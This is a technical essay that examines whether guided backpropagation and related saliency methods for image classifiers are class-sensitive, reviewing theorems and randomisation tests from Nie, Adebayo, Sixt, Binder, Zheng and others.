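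The distance can depend on whether we keep the signs of the scores. In the two-pixel network described earlier, the plain gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" are exact opposites but become identical if we take absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) mentions a similar reversal, in which integrated gradients failed a test with randomised weights when researchers compared unsigned maps but passed when they compared signed ones.

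The small distance between guided maps is more informative than the large one between plain gradient maps, since independent noise would increase the distance between two maps. The small distance could still partly reflect the scale of the maps. A rank correlation rules this out because it compares only the order of the pixels by score. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) computed this correlation for 1,000 ImageNet photographs in VGG-16, comparing the maps for the classes the network scored as most and least likely. The most likely class is usually in the photograph and the least likely almost never is, so the two maps should have little in common. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer they tested.

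Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran a similar check with an ordinary correlation on VOC and COCO, and guided backpropagation was again the least class-sensitive method. They add that a low correlation is necessary for a good map but doesn't prove that the map is good. Noise, for example, would also give a low correlation.

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeated the distance test on VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, using 1,000 photographs and the same two classes each time. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet again produced much smaller distances than the plain gradient. The paper also shows guided maps for a bull mastiff and a tiger cat in the same photograph, and the two maps look very similar.

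### A panda classified as a busby

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues changed the network's prediction instead of choosing a different logit for the same image. They shifted the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly, in the directions that most increased the network's error. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot between the original and altered photographs, while the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

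The image changed here as well as the target class, so some of the forward masks changed too. The guided map still hardly changed, which strengthens the case that it is insensitive to the class. The result for the plain gradient is harder to interpret. Its map might have changed just as much after a random disturbance of the same size that left the prediction at "panda", and Nie and colleagues don't report such a control. It is also unclear what a correct "busby" map would look like, since the change that produced the prediction was spread over the whole image.

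### Why a random network returns the photograph

Nie and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about a network that has learned nothing. The network has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. We cut the image $x$ into overlapping patches $y_1,\dots,y_J$ and write each patch as a list of $p$ numbers. The $N$ filters $w_1,\dots,w_N$ also have $p$ numbers each. If $V_{ij,k}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at position $j$ to logit $k$, then the logit is

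$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}V_{ij,k}\,\text{ReLU}(w_i^T y_j).$$

Every weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

In the backward pass, the top gradient at the ReLU for filter $i$ and position $j$ is simply $V_{ij,k}$. Guided backpropagation clips it if it is negative, applies the forward mask, and multiplies what remains by the filter. At position $j$, it therefore adds the following to the map:

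$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\cdot\mathbb{1}[w_i^T y_j>0]\cdot w_i$$

The target class appears only in the weights $V_{ij,k}$. Before clipping, these weights average zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Clipping sets the negative ones to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average becomes positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,c$$

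This average is the same for every logit $k$.

The forward mask does something similar to the filters. It keeps a filter only if $w_i^T y_j$ is positive, which means that the filter points to the same side as the patch. We can split each remaining filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles point in all directions equally often, so they cancel out on average. The parts along the patch are all positive, so they don't cancel. The average is therefore a multiple of the patch itself:

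$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w_i^T y_j>0]\,w_i\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

For example, if the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the patch is (1, 0), the mask keeps the first two filters, and their average equals the patch. If the patch is (2, 1), the mask keeps the same two filters, so the average is still (1, 0), which points in a slightly different direction from the patch. To reproduce every possible patch, we need many filters that point in many directions.

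The upper weights and the filters are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. With many filters, the sum at position $j$ is close to $N$ times that product:

$$N\cdot\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

(Nie and colleagues give each of the two averages as twice the value here, because they leave out the clipped weights and masked filters instead of counting them as zeros. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference.)

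The last step puts the patches back in their places and adds them where they overlap. Away from the border, every pixel lies in about the same number of patches. If all patches have the same length $\lVert y_j\rVert$, the sum is a multiple of $x$, and the guided map for any logit is approximately the input image. Patches in real photographs differ in length, since bright patches have larger values than dark ones. Dividing each patch by its length removes this difference, so we should expect a copy of the photograph in which dark areas stand out more.

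The theorem needs both of the zeroing steps at the ReLU. Nie and colleagues prove that the other two methods produce random noise in this network:

| Method | Average upper weight | Average filter | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | along the patch | noise |
| Deconvnet | positive | 0 | noise |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | along the patch | the image |

They extend the argument to deeper networks with random weights by replacing $V_{ij,k}$ with the top gradient at the first ReLU layer. This gradient is a sum of many random terms with mean zero, so they approximate it by a normal distribution with mean zero and continue as before. In an experiment on a VGG-16 with random weights, the guided map showed every fine detail of the tabby photograph. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025)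 later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions about the weights.

A clear guided map is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about the objects in the image.

### Why small filters matter

How many filters does the approximation require? Nie and colleagues cite a bound from statistics which says that, to estimate the average filter with an error below $\varepsilon$, a number of filters on the order of

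$$N\approx\frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, apart from some factors that the bound leaves unspecified. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels has $p=27$ weights. For an error of 0.1, this gives 27 / 0.01 = 2,700, so the number is in the thousands.

Each unit in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input, not a small patch, so for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, $p$ is 150,528. By the same formula, the layer would need about 15 million units. Nie and colleagues tested a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, and its guided map was noise. A random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognisable cat.

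They also varied the size of both networks. The convolutional maps improved steadily as the number of filters rose from 8 to 64. For the fully connected network, they had to shrink the image to 64 × 64 pixels to make the computation feasible, and even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

By the formula, 64 or even 256 filters of this size are far too few for an error of 0.1, but we can evidently recognise a cat in a much rougher reconstruction. The bound is therefore useful mainly for showing how strongly the required number of filters depends on their size. We can't use it to predict how accurate the copy will be in a real network, since the first layer of VGG-16 has only 64 filters.

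### How max-pooling replaces the forward mask

The theorem predicts noise for the deconvnet, but in VGG-16 the deconvnet produced a recognisable image of a cat. Nie and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's max-pooling layers, which the network in the theorem lacks.

The deconvnet ignores the forward mask, so without pooling it uses filters that point away from the patch as often as filters that point towards it, and they cancel out. When a max-pooling layer follows the ReLU, it selects, for each filter, the position in a small window where the filter responded most strongly. The switch then sends the backward signal only to that position. If the filter responded positively anywhere in the window, it points towards the patch at the selected position. In most windows, the switch therefore has the same effect as the forward mask, and the deconvnet's formula becomes approximately the guided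 one.

If the four responses in a 2 × 2 window were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one would be positive in 15 of 16 windows. The true share is probably lower, because neighbouring patches overlap and their responses are therefore related.

The switches cause two kinds of error. When no response in a window is positive, pooling still selects a position, and the deconvnet sends a signal there. When several are positive, pooling keeps only one. Adding filters improves the guided map but doesn't remove these errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the odd texture in deconvnet pictures.

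They checked the prediction by adding a max-pooling layer to the small random network. The deconvnet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, and the other two methods behaved as before. The result fits Springenberg and colleagues' 2015 finding that the deconvnet failed on a network without switches.

### From random weights to trained ones

The weights of a trained network are no longer independent random draws, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Nie and colleagues give two arguments for extending its conclusion to trained networks, and the first is much stronger than the second.

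Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation recovers the whole image in a random network but only part of it in a trained one. Random filters point in all directions, so some respond to any patch, whereas trained filters point in only some directions. Many trained filters in the first layer detect edges, for example, so a patch of smooth sky may activate few or none of them. The forward masks then block that patch from the map. Higher layers filter out more patterns. This fits the pictures, in which the random VGG-16 reproduced the whole photograph and the trained one lost much of the background. The paper also compared guided maps with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The results looked similar at first glance, but the guided maps left out some background that the edge detector kept.

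The second argument is meant to show that this filtering doesn't depend on the class. Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the incoming weights of two neurons, numbers 26 and 44, in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. Both histograms were narrow, almost identical bell curves around zero. They infer that any two neurons in this layer have almost the same guided gradient with respect to the image. Each logit's map is then a weighted average of nearly identical pictures, so it looks nearly the same whatever the weights are.

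But a histogram shows how often each weight value occurs, not which input each weight belongs to. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 3 for an "ear" feature and −1 for a "wheel" feature, while another has −1 for "ear" and 3 for "wheel". Their histograms are the same, but after clipping, the first neuron sends a signal only to the ear feature and the second only to the wheel feature. Two neurons are also a small sample of the 4,096 in this layer.

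Another problem is that the inference from similar histograms to similar gradients does not depend on backward clipping, so it should also hold for the plain gradient. The plain gradient of every logit would then be a multiple of the same picture, and the maps for different classes could differ only in strength and sign. But in Nie and colleagues' own experiments, the plain gradient changed greatly with the class. The argument also cannot apply to ResNet-50, which has no hidden fully connected layer, yet its guided maps of the tabby were still nearly the same for different logits.

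Their conclusion could be right for another reason. If the trained weights in the upper layers are similar enough to random ones, clipping leaves a positive average at every neuron, as in the theorem, and the part of the signal that all classes share dominates. The bell-shaped histograms are compatible with this but don't establish it, because they don't show how the weights depend on one another.

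An experiment with partly trained networks supports the conclusion without using the histograms. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided map of the tabby. Once they had loaded the weights through the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network.

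In that network, the last two convolutional layers and all three fully connected layers were still random, so its "tabby" output was no more related to tabbies than any other output. Since the guided map looked the same as the one from the trained network, its appearance can't depend much on what the upper layers have learned about classes. The evidence is visual and covers only a few photographs, but it tests the disputed claim more directly than the histograms do.

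They also tried the reverse, randomising a single layer of the trained network. Randomising the very first layer made the map blurry. Randomising the first layer of the third block gave a sharp map with a lot of background, and randomising the first layer of the fifth block gave a sharp map without background. The early layers therefore influenced the map most.

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is "doing nothing but (partial) image recovery" and is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The experiments support a narrower claim, because the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the photograph remain in the map, and every logit depends on their output. If the leaves behind a cat disappear from a guided map, we can learn something about which patterns the convolutional layers pass on, but not which of those patterns raised the "tabby" logit.

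The maps for two classes are also only nearly identical. A correlation close to 1 or a small distance doesn't show whether any faint difference between them falls on the right object. Testing that would require images that contain several classes. The 10,000-photograph test could not have detected such a signal because it compared random pairs of classes, most of them absent from the photographs.

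## What happens to the map when the network's weights are randomised

The weight randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, usually from the top layer down. It then compares the new map with the original for the same target class.

The test works because the lower layers of an image classifier detect patterns such as edges and textures, and the upper layers turn these patterns into a logit for each class. If we randomise the last layer, a high logit for "junco", a small bird, is no longer evidence that the photograph shows a junco, although the lower layers respond to the photograph as before. If the "junco" map stays the same, it can't depend on what the last layer had learned about juncos, so it can't explain why the network gave "junco" a higher logit than other classes.

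Randomising the weights can show that a method is insensitive to them, but a map that changes may still be wrong. A method that returned new random noise every time would pass this test, and would also pass when the target class is changed.

### Layer by layer from the top

Nie and colleagues had already inspected guided maps from partly random networks by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a general test with numerical scores. In the cascading version, they randomise the top layer, then the top two, and so on until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained.

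"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, for photographs and randomises it in 17 stages. It also uses a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). It draws the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and reports identical results with a uniform one.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after randomisation with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of two pictures in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. The fourth was the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate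 the measures, they compared plain gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

Randomising the upper layers changed the plain gradient map and Grad-CAM, a coarse map that weights a late layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the target logit. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by Grad-CAM, showed "no change regardless of model degradation". The guided maps also stayed almost the same when only one layer was randomised, whichever layer it was.

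The result for Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure. When measured by SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided maps did, and both were at the top of the range. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may be enough to keep their SSIM high.

Guided maps do sometimes change when weights are randomised. In a footnote to *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report that they confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that kept guided and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomised. Their report fits Nie and colleagues' observation that randomising the first layer blurs the guided map. One figure in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows two nearly indistinguishable guided maps of an X-ray, one from a trained Inception v4 and one from the same network with entirely random weights. The bug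 may have affected this comparison, because the second network's early layers were also random.

The finding about the upper layers doesn't depend on the faulty code. Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascading test on VGG-16 using different software and 200 ImageNet photographs, and the guided map stayed identical when they randomised the last layer. This part of the result matters most for class-sensitivity because the last layer computes the class logits.

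### A network trained on random labels

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for over 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. If a doctor's software produced the same map whether it was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, we could learn nothing from the map about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

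Plain gradient maps differed substantially between networks trained on the true labels and networks trained on shuffled labels. Guided maps also differed visibly, but those from the shuffled-label networks still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure, because someone who saw only the shuffled-label map would find it plausible. I think the result is milder than the one for randomised upper layers. Shuffled labels change what every layer learns, including the lower layers that guided maps depend on, so we should expect some change in the maps.

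The maps look plausible partly because convolution tends to bring out edges, whether or not the network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues show this with one 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the activations. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the plain gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\;w_{kl}$$

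In a uniform region, such as clear sky, the ReLU is active at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, it is active at some positions and inactive at others, so the value changes. The forward masks of a random filter can therefore produce an outline in a map.

### Why the starting signal can stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues asked why several other methods fail the same test. They tested guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, RectGrad (a stricter relative of guided backpropagation), Excitation backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods all replace the gradient's backward rule with another one. All were largely insensitive to the later layers except DeepLIFT and one version of LRP that amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input.

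For some of these methods, a theorem about matrices explains the failure. Excitation backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and the version of LRP called $\text{LRP}_{\alpha1\beta0}$ share the $z^+$ rule, which passes back a quantity called relevance instead of a derivative. Suppose unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ in the next layer through the weight $w_{ij}$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, unit $i$ receives

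$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{\max(0,\,a_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\,a_k w_{kj})}\,R_j$$

For example, if three units contribute 6, 2 and −3 to a unit whose relevance is 8, they receive relevances of 6, 2 and 0. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass multiplies it by a product of such matrices.

Multiplying by a non-negative matrix mixes the columns of the product so far using only positive weights or zeros. The new columns therefore lie between the old ones, and with each multiplication they point in more similar directions. Sixt and colleagues prove that in the limit the product has rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form $C=c\,\gamma^T$, and for any starting signal $v$

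$$Cv=(\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the starting signal affects only the map's strength and possibly its sign. The picture $c$ is the same for every class.

The two-pixel network from earlier shows how fast this can happen. All its hidden weights are positive, so after the first clipping its guided backward pass is also a product of non-negative matrices. The cosine between the "cat" and "dog" maps, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, is 0.80 with one hidden layer, 0.976 with two and 0.997 with three. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, and the chains converged within seven multiplications, up to rounding error.

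The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. With 1 × 1 convolutions, which don't mix neighbouring positions, convergence happens only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so convergence can spread across the image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

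The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which multiplies by the network's ordinary weights, many of them negative in a trained network. The clipping also depends on the signal, so the backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues say the clipping leads to a different failure, for which they cite Nie and colleagues' theory.

| Backward rule | Explanation of the convergence |
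|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, $\text{LRP}_{\alpha1\beta0}$ | Rank-one theorem for non-negative matrices |
| PatternAttribution | Partly measured, no general proof |
| $\text{LRP}_{\alpha2\beta1}$, which also passes back some negative relevance | Measured, no general proof |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | Measured, but the theorem does not apply |
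| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

### Measuring how fast two signals align

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by replacing the backward signal at a chosen layer with two random vectors and carrying both back through the same network. At each lower layer, they calculated the cosine between the two resulting signals, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. If the cosine approaches 1, the signals passed to the layers below differ only in strength, even though they started from different vectors.

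Sixt and colleagues used five random vectors for each of 200 photographs, in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Every method except DeepLIFT and the version of LRP equivalent to gradient times input reached at least 0.99, although one LRP variant with a large negative part converged less strongly in VGG-16. So guided backpropagation aligns the signals too, even though the theorem doesn't explain why. In a separate test, they compared the map for the true class with the map for a random logit. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

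Signals with a cosine near 1 can still carry some class information, because in convolutional layers Sixt and colleagues compute the cosine separately at each position in the feature map. Two signals can have a cosine of 1 at every position even if one is much stronger on the left and the other on the right. They saw something similar when they tested a mixed version of LRP, which uses a non-converging rule in the fully connected layers and a converging one below. In VGG-16, randomising the weights mostly changed how bright each region of the map was, while the details within a region stayed the same. A method could in principle use regional brightness to point to the right object, even if it can't select which edges to draw there.

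DeepLIFT compares each activation with the activation for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the photograph, and carries positive and negative contributions back separately. At each layer, a negative weight can turn a negative contribution into a positive one, or vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues stopped the positive and negative chains from influencing each other in this way, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

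This suggests that negative values in the backward pass carry much of the information that separates classes, as the −1 did in the two-pixel network.

### Does the test ask the right question?

Critics of the randomisation test have argued that a good map might stay much the same for reasons unrelated to the method, and that a bad map might pass.

One concern with the randomisation test is that an ImageNet photograph often has one main object against a plain background, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a picture of that object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the first object and another to name the second. They then compared the maps from both with maps from a random network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation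 both passed, because their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of the random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

This is good evidence that guided maps depend on training. It doesn't show that they depend on the upper layers, because the networks in the comparison differ in every layer. Training a network only to name shapes does little to make it detect digits, so its lower layers may not pass the digit on. The digit would then disappear from the guided map for every logit. To test class-sensitivity, we would need to take one network that recognises both objects and either change its target class or randomise only its upper layers.

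Alexander Binder and colleagues raise several other problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The simplest concerns noise. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $C$ is a small constant. The covariance of two unrelated noise patterns is zero on average, so the factor is close to zero and the maps look as if randomisation had changed them completely. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues shows this too, since noise scored about zero on all their measures. A noisy method therefore has an advantage, and part of the plain gradient's good result may be due to its noise.

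People still treat passing the randomisation test as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a more interpretable type of image classifier, reports low correlations between its maps before and after randomisation, and takes them as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But noise would also have produced low correlations. This objection weakens the case for the plain gradient, but it doesn't help guided backpropagation, which failed because its maps stayed the same.

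Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the randomised upper layers. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map gives that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and computed LRP maps. Areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed dark, while a fish's outline and a flagstick stayed visible.

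The argument explains why the lake should stay dark, but not why the visible parts should keep the same relative scores. A trained $g$ and a random $g$ weigh the same patterns differently, so a map that explains the logit should become brighter in some places and darker in others.

The test is harder to interpret for networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so much of the signal bypasses any weights randomised inside the block. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values. If the output has barely changed, a faithful map shouldn't change much either. The test is therefore more convincing if we also check how much the logits changed. Randomising the final classification layer avoids the problem, since no skip connection bypasses it in a ResNet.

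Their most general argument is that channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the layers above them are random, so maps before and after randomisation should resemble each other to some extent. This is a reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. However, the activations below the randomised layers are the same whichever logit we choose, so if they determine a map almost completely, we can learn little from it about the choice between classes.

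Binder and colleagues were also concerned that randomisation tests conflict with occlusion tests. When they covered the highest-scoring regions with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output much better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. But a map can do well on this test without being class-sensitive. If a photograph contains only one main object, covering it will usually lower the predicted class's score, so any map that finds the object will do well. Occlusion results also depend on the procedure. Sixt and colleagues cite the ROAR benchmark, which removes the top-scoring pixels and then retrains the network. In that benchmark, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than choosing pixels at random.

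Anna Hedström and colleagues have tried to fix the randomisation test, first in a 2023 workshop paper and then in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). According to Zheng and colleagues, the 2023 version uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Averaging over samples should reduce noisy methods' unfair advantage, so it could change the ranking. It seems less likely to help guided backpropagation, whose maps have little noise.

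The test is useful for rejecting a particular claim about a map, but not for choosing the best method. For guided backpropagation, the result for the upper layers also agrees with the experiments that changed the target class without randomising the weights.

### One rule behind several methods

The randomisation test has shaped guided backpropagation's reputation. The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still uses it as the example of a method that fails because it modifies the backward rule. Zheng and colleagues accept that guided maps stay largely the same when the weights are randomised, but disagree about what this shows. They argue that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition belong to one family, and that their maps copy parts of the input for the same reason.

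The family is defined by what they call the negative filtering rule. Each unit in a layer has an activation and receives a backward signal, and the products of the two are summed over the layer. A negative filtering rule sets some terms of the ordinary backward pass to zero in a way that increases this sum. (They define the sum over the layer below, which is equivalent for guided backpropagation without bias terms.) In the earlier four-unit example, the two active units had activations 3 and 2 and received the signals −2 and 5. The plain gradient gives $3\cdot(-2)+2\cdot5=4$. Guided backpropagation removes the negative term, which raises the sum to 10.

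A larger sum means the backward signal is better aligned with the activations. Guided backpropagation always increases the sum when it removes a negative signal at an active unit. RectGrad can lower the sum because it also removes positive products below a threshold. For example, if the products are 1, 2 and 10 and the threshold is 5, the sum falls from 13 to 10. The inequality therefore holds for RectGrad only if the negative products it removes outweigh the small positive ones.

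Nie and colleagues proved their theorem about image recovery for normally distributed weights. Zheng and colleagues extend it to any weights that average zero and are isotropic, meaning that a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. With enough filters in one hidden layer, the map from any negative filtering rule is then approximately a scaled copy of the image.

A filter with two weights can be plotted as a point. Points spread evenly around a ring are isotropic but not normally distributed. If we draw each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, the points fill a square, and diagonal directions become more common because the corners stick out. Zheng and colleagues predicted that ring-shaped weights would recover the image about as well as normal ones, and that uniform weights would do worse. Experiments on VGG-16 confirmed both predictions. The uniform weights distorted the colours,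 but the maps still resembled the photographs, so isotropy affects the quality of the copy more than whether it appears.

According to a second theorem for deeper networks, if the signal arriving at a hidden layer matches that layer's activations, the map below it matches the image better than it would with a random signal. Alignment near the output should therefore improve alignment further down. To test this, Zheng and colleagues started with the plain gradient and switched layers to the guided rule one at a time, from the top down. The cosine similarity between the map and the image rose as they switched more layers.

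The second theorem assumes that a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. Random weights in large layers come close to this. In the trained VGG-16, the vectors were less orthogonal and varied more in length, and the maps matched the photographs less well. For trained networks, support for the theory therefore comes more from the measurements than from the proof.

### Removing weights instead of randomising them

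Zheng and colleagues found that replacing the weights in the upper layers with random values had little effect on guided maps, but setting most of them to zero removed much of the maps' content. For the zeroing test, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers, about ten out of 4,096. In the convolutional layers, they kept only the first row and first column of each filter, or five of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter. The loss of content shows that guided maps depend at least partly on the upper layers.

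One proposed explanation for the difference between a random layer and a layer with very few weights left is alignment. A random layer still has many filters pointing in many directions, so after clipping it can pass on a signal that resembles the activations below it. A layer with very few weights left can't do this.

The experiment shows that guided maps depend on the upper layers having enough connections for the signal to get through. It doesn't show that the maps depend on what those connections have learned. Randomisation is a better test of that because it destroys the learned values but keeps the connections, and it hardly changes the map.

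Zheng and colleagues also present the result as evidence against the rank-one theory, which they say predicts that maps stay the same after any change to the top layers. I don't find this convincing, because the theorem never applied to guided backpropagation or RectGrad. Even for the $z^+$ rule, it excludes matrices whose limit has zero columns or columns at right angles, and removing nearly all the weights can easily create both.

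They ran a better experiment on the activation scales that Binder and colleagues emphasised. In a chosen layer of VGG-16, they passed back a signal from only the largest tenth of the activations, and then from only the smallest tenth of the non-zero ones. The two maps differed in how well they matched the photograph when the signal started from a low layer, but not when it started from a high one. Large activations are therefore not necessary for the stable picture, at least with these backward rules.

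### Does the map show the information used?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that we have been misreading these maps. In their view, a guided map shows the input information that the network uses for its decision, rather than scoring how much each pixel matters. Background such as leaves disappears because, unlike the bird's edges, it doesn't activate units in the higher layers.

If the map is a partial copy of the image, a negative score can be part of the picture, like a dark pixel, and is not necessarily evidence against the class. Zheng and colleagues deleted either the pixels with small absolute scores or those with low signed scores, which include the strongly negative ones. The results of the first method were more closely related to whether the network had classified the image correctly.

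Researchers also fed the guided map back into the network as an input image and compared the resulting contributions to the predicted class's logit with those from the original image. For a ResNet-18 with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the images fell into two groups. In one group, the map alone led to much the same contributions, and the network had usually classified the images correctly. In the other, the contributions changed a lot, and errors were more common.

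A further experiment used backdoors, patterns that an attacker plants during training so that the network outputs a chosen class whenever they appear. The guided maps highlighted the planted pattern for all four types of attack. Feeding the map to the network preserved most of the decision for BadNet and Dynamic, but not for InputAware and WaNet. WaNet slightly distorts the whole image instead of adding a separate pattern, so its effect depends on the image's content.

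These results support the claim that guided maps contain information the network can use. But the network might also recognise many objects from the output of an edge detector, which uses no information from the network. Feeding edge-detector outputs back in the same way would show how much the guided rule adds.

The word "used" is also ambiguous. As the results from partly trained networks suggested, a guided map can show which patterns the lower layers pass on to all the logits. But "the information used for its decision" suggests that the map shows what counted in favour of the chosen class, and the theory gives no reason to expect this. According to Zheng and colleagues' own account, the map stays the same when random weights replace the upper layers, because alignment is preserved. The "information used" would then be the same for a trained "junco" logit as for a random one.

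## Stricter filtering: rectified gradients and learned masks

Guided backpropagation filters signals only by the signs of a unit's activation and top gradient. A barely active unit with a tiny positive top gradient passes its signal on, just like a strongly active unit with a large one. RectGrad (Rectified Gradient) also uses size, so it blocks weak positive signals. A later method, Disentangled Masked Backpropagation, learns which signals to pass for each image and keeps negative ones.

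### Noise as a failure to filter

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, designed RectGrad to remove the noise from plain gradient maps, which they attribute to the forward pass. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not it matters for the class. Background patterns therefore stay active up to the high layers, and their forward masks let the gradient through on the way back. Earlier researchers had proposed three other explanations. The scattered pixels might really matter to the network, the gradient might jump around because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, or the logit might have levelled off, so that important pixels get small gradients.

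To show that gradient maps can highlight irrelevant pixels, they covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. Because the patch was always the same, it couldn't help distinguish the classes, but the plain gradient maps still gave it non-zero scores. This doesn't quite prove that the maps were wrong, because a gradient describes what would happen if the patch changed, and the network was never trained to ignore such changes.

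Kim and colleagues also outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and removed activations on either the object or the background. Removing object activations reduced the gap between the correct logit and the next-highest logit more than removing background activations did. Yet the feature maps seemed to retain background patterns about as often as object patterns. The hypothesis depends on this last observation, which they made by eye and left for others to measure.

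### The threshold

Let $a$ be a ReLU's output and $g$ its top gradient. RectGrad passes on

$$\mathbb{1}[a\cdot g>\tau]\cdot g$$

The product $a\cdot g$ estimates how much the unit contributes to the logit, and the threshold $\tau$ sets how large this contribution must be.

With $\tau=0$, this is the guided rule. If a ReLU is inactive, its output $a$ is 0, so $a\cdot g$ is 0 and the signal stops. If it is active, $a$ is positive, so $a\cdot g$ is positive exactly when $g$ is. The condition $a\cdot g>0$ therefore combines the forward mask and backward clipping. In the earlier four-unit example, the products are −6, 0, 10 and 0, so only the third unit passes its signal.

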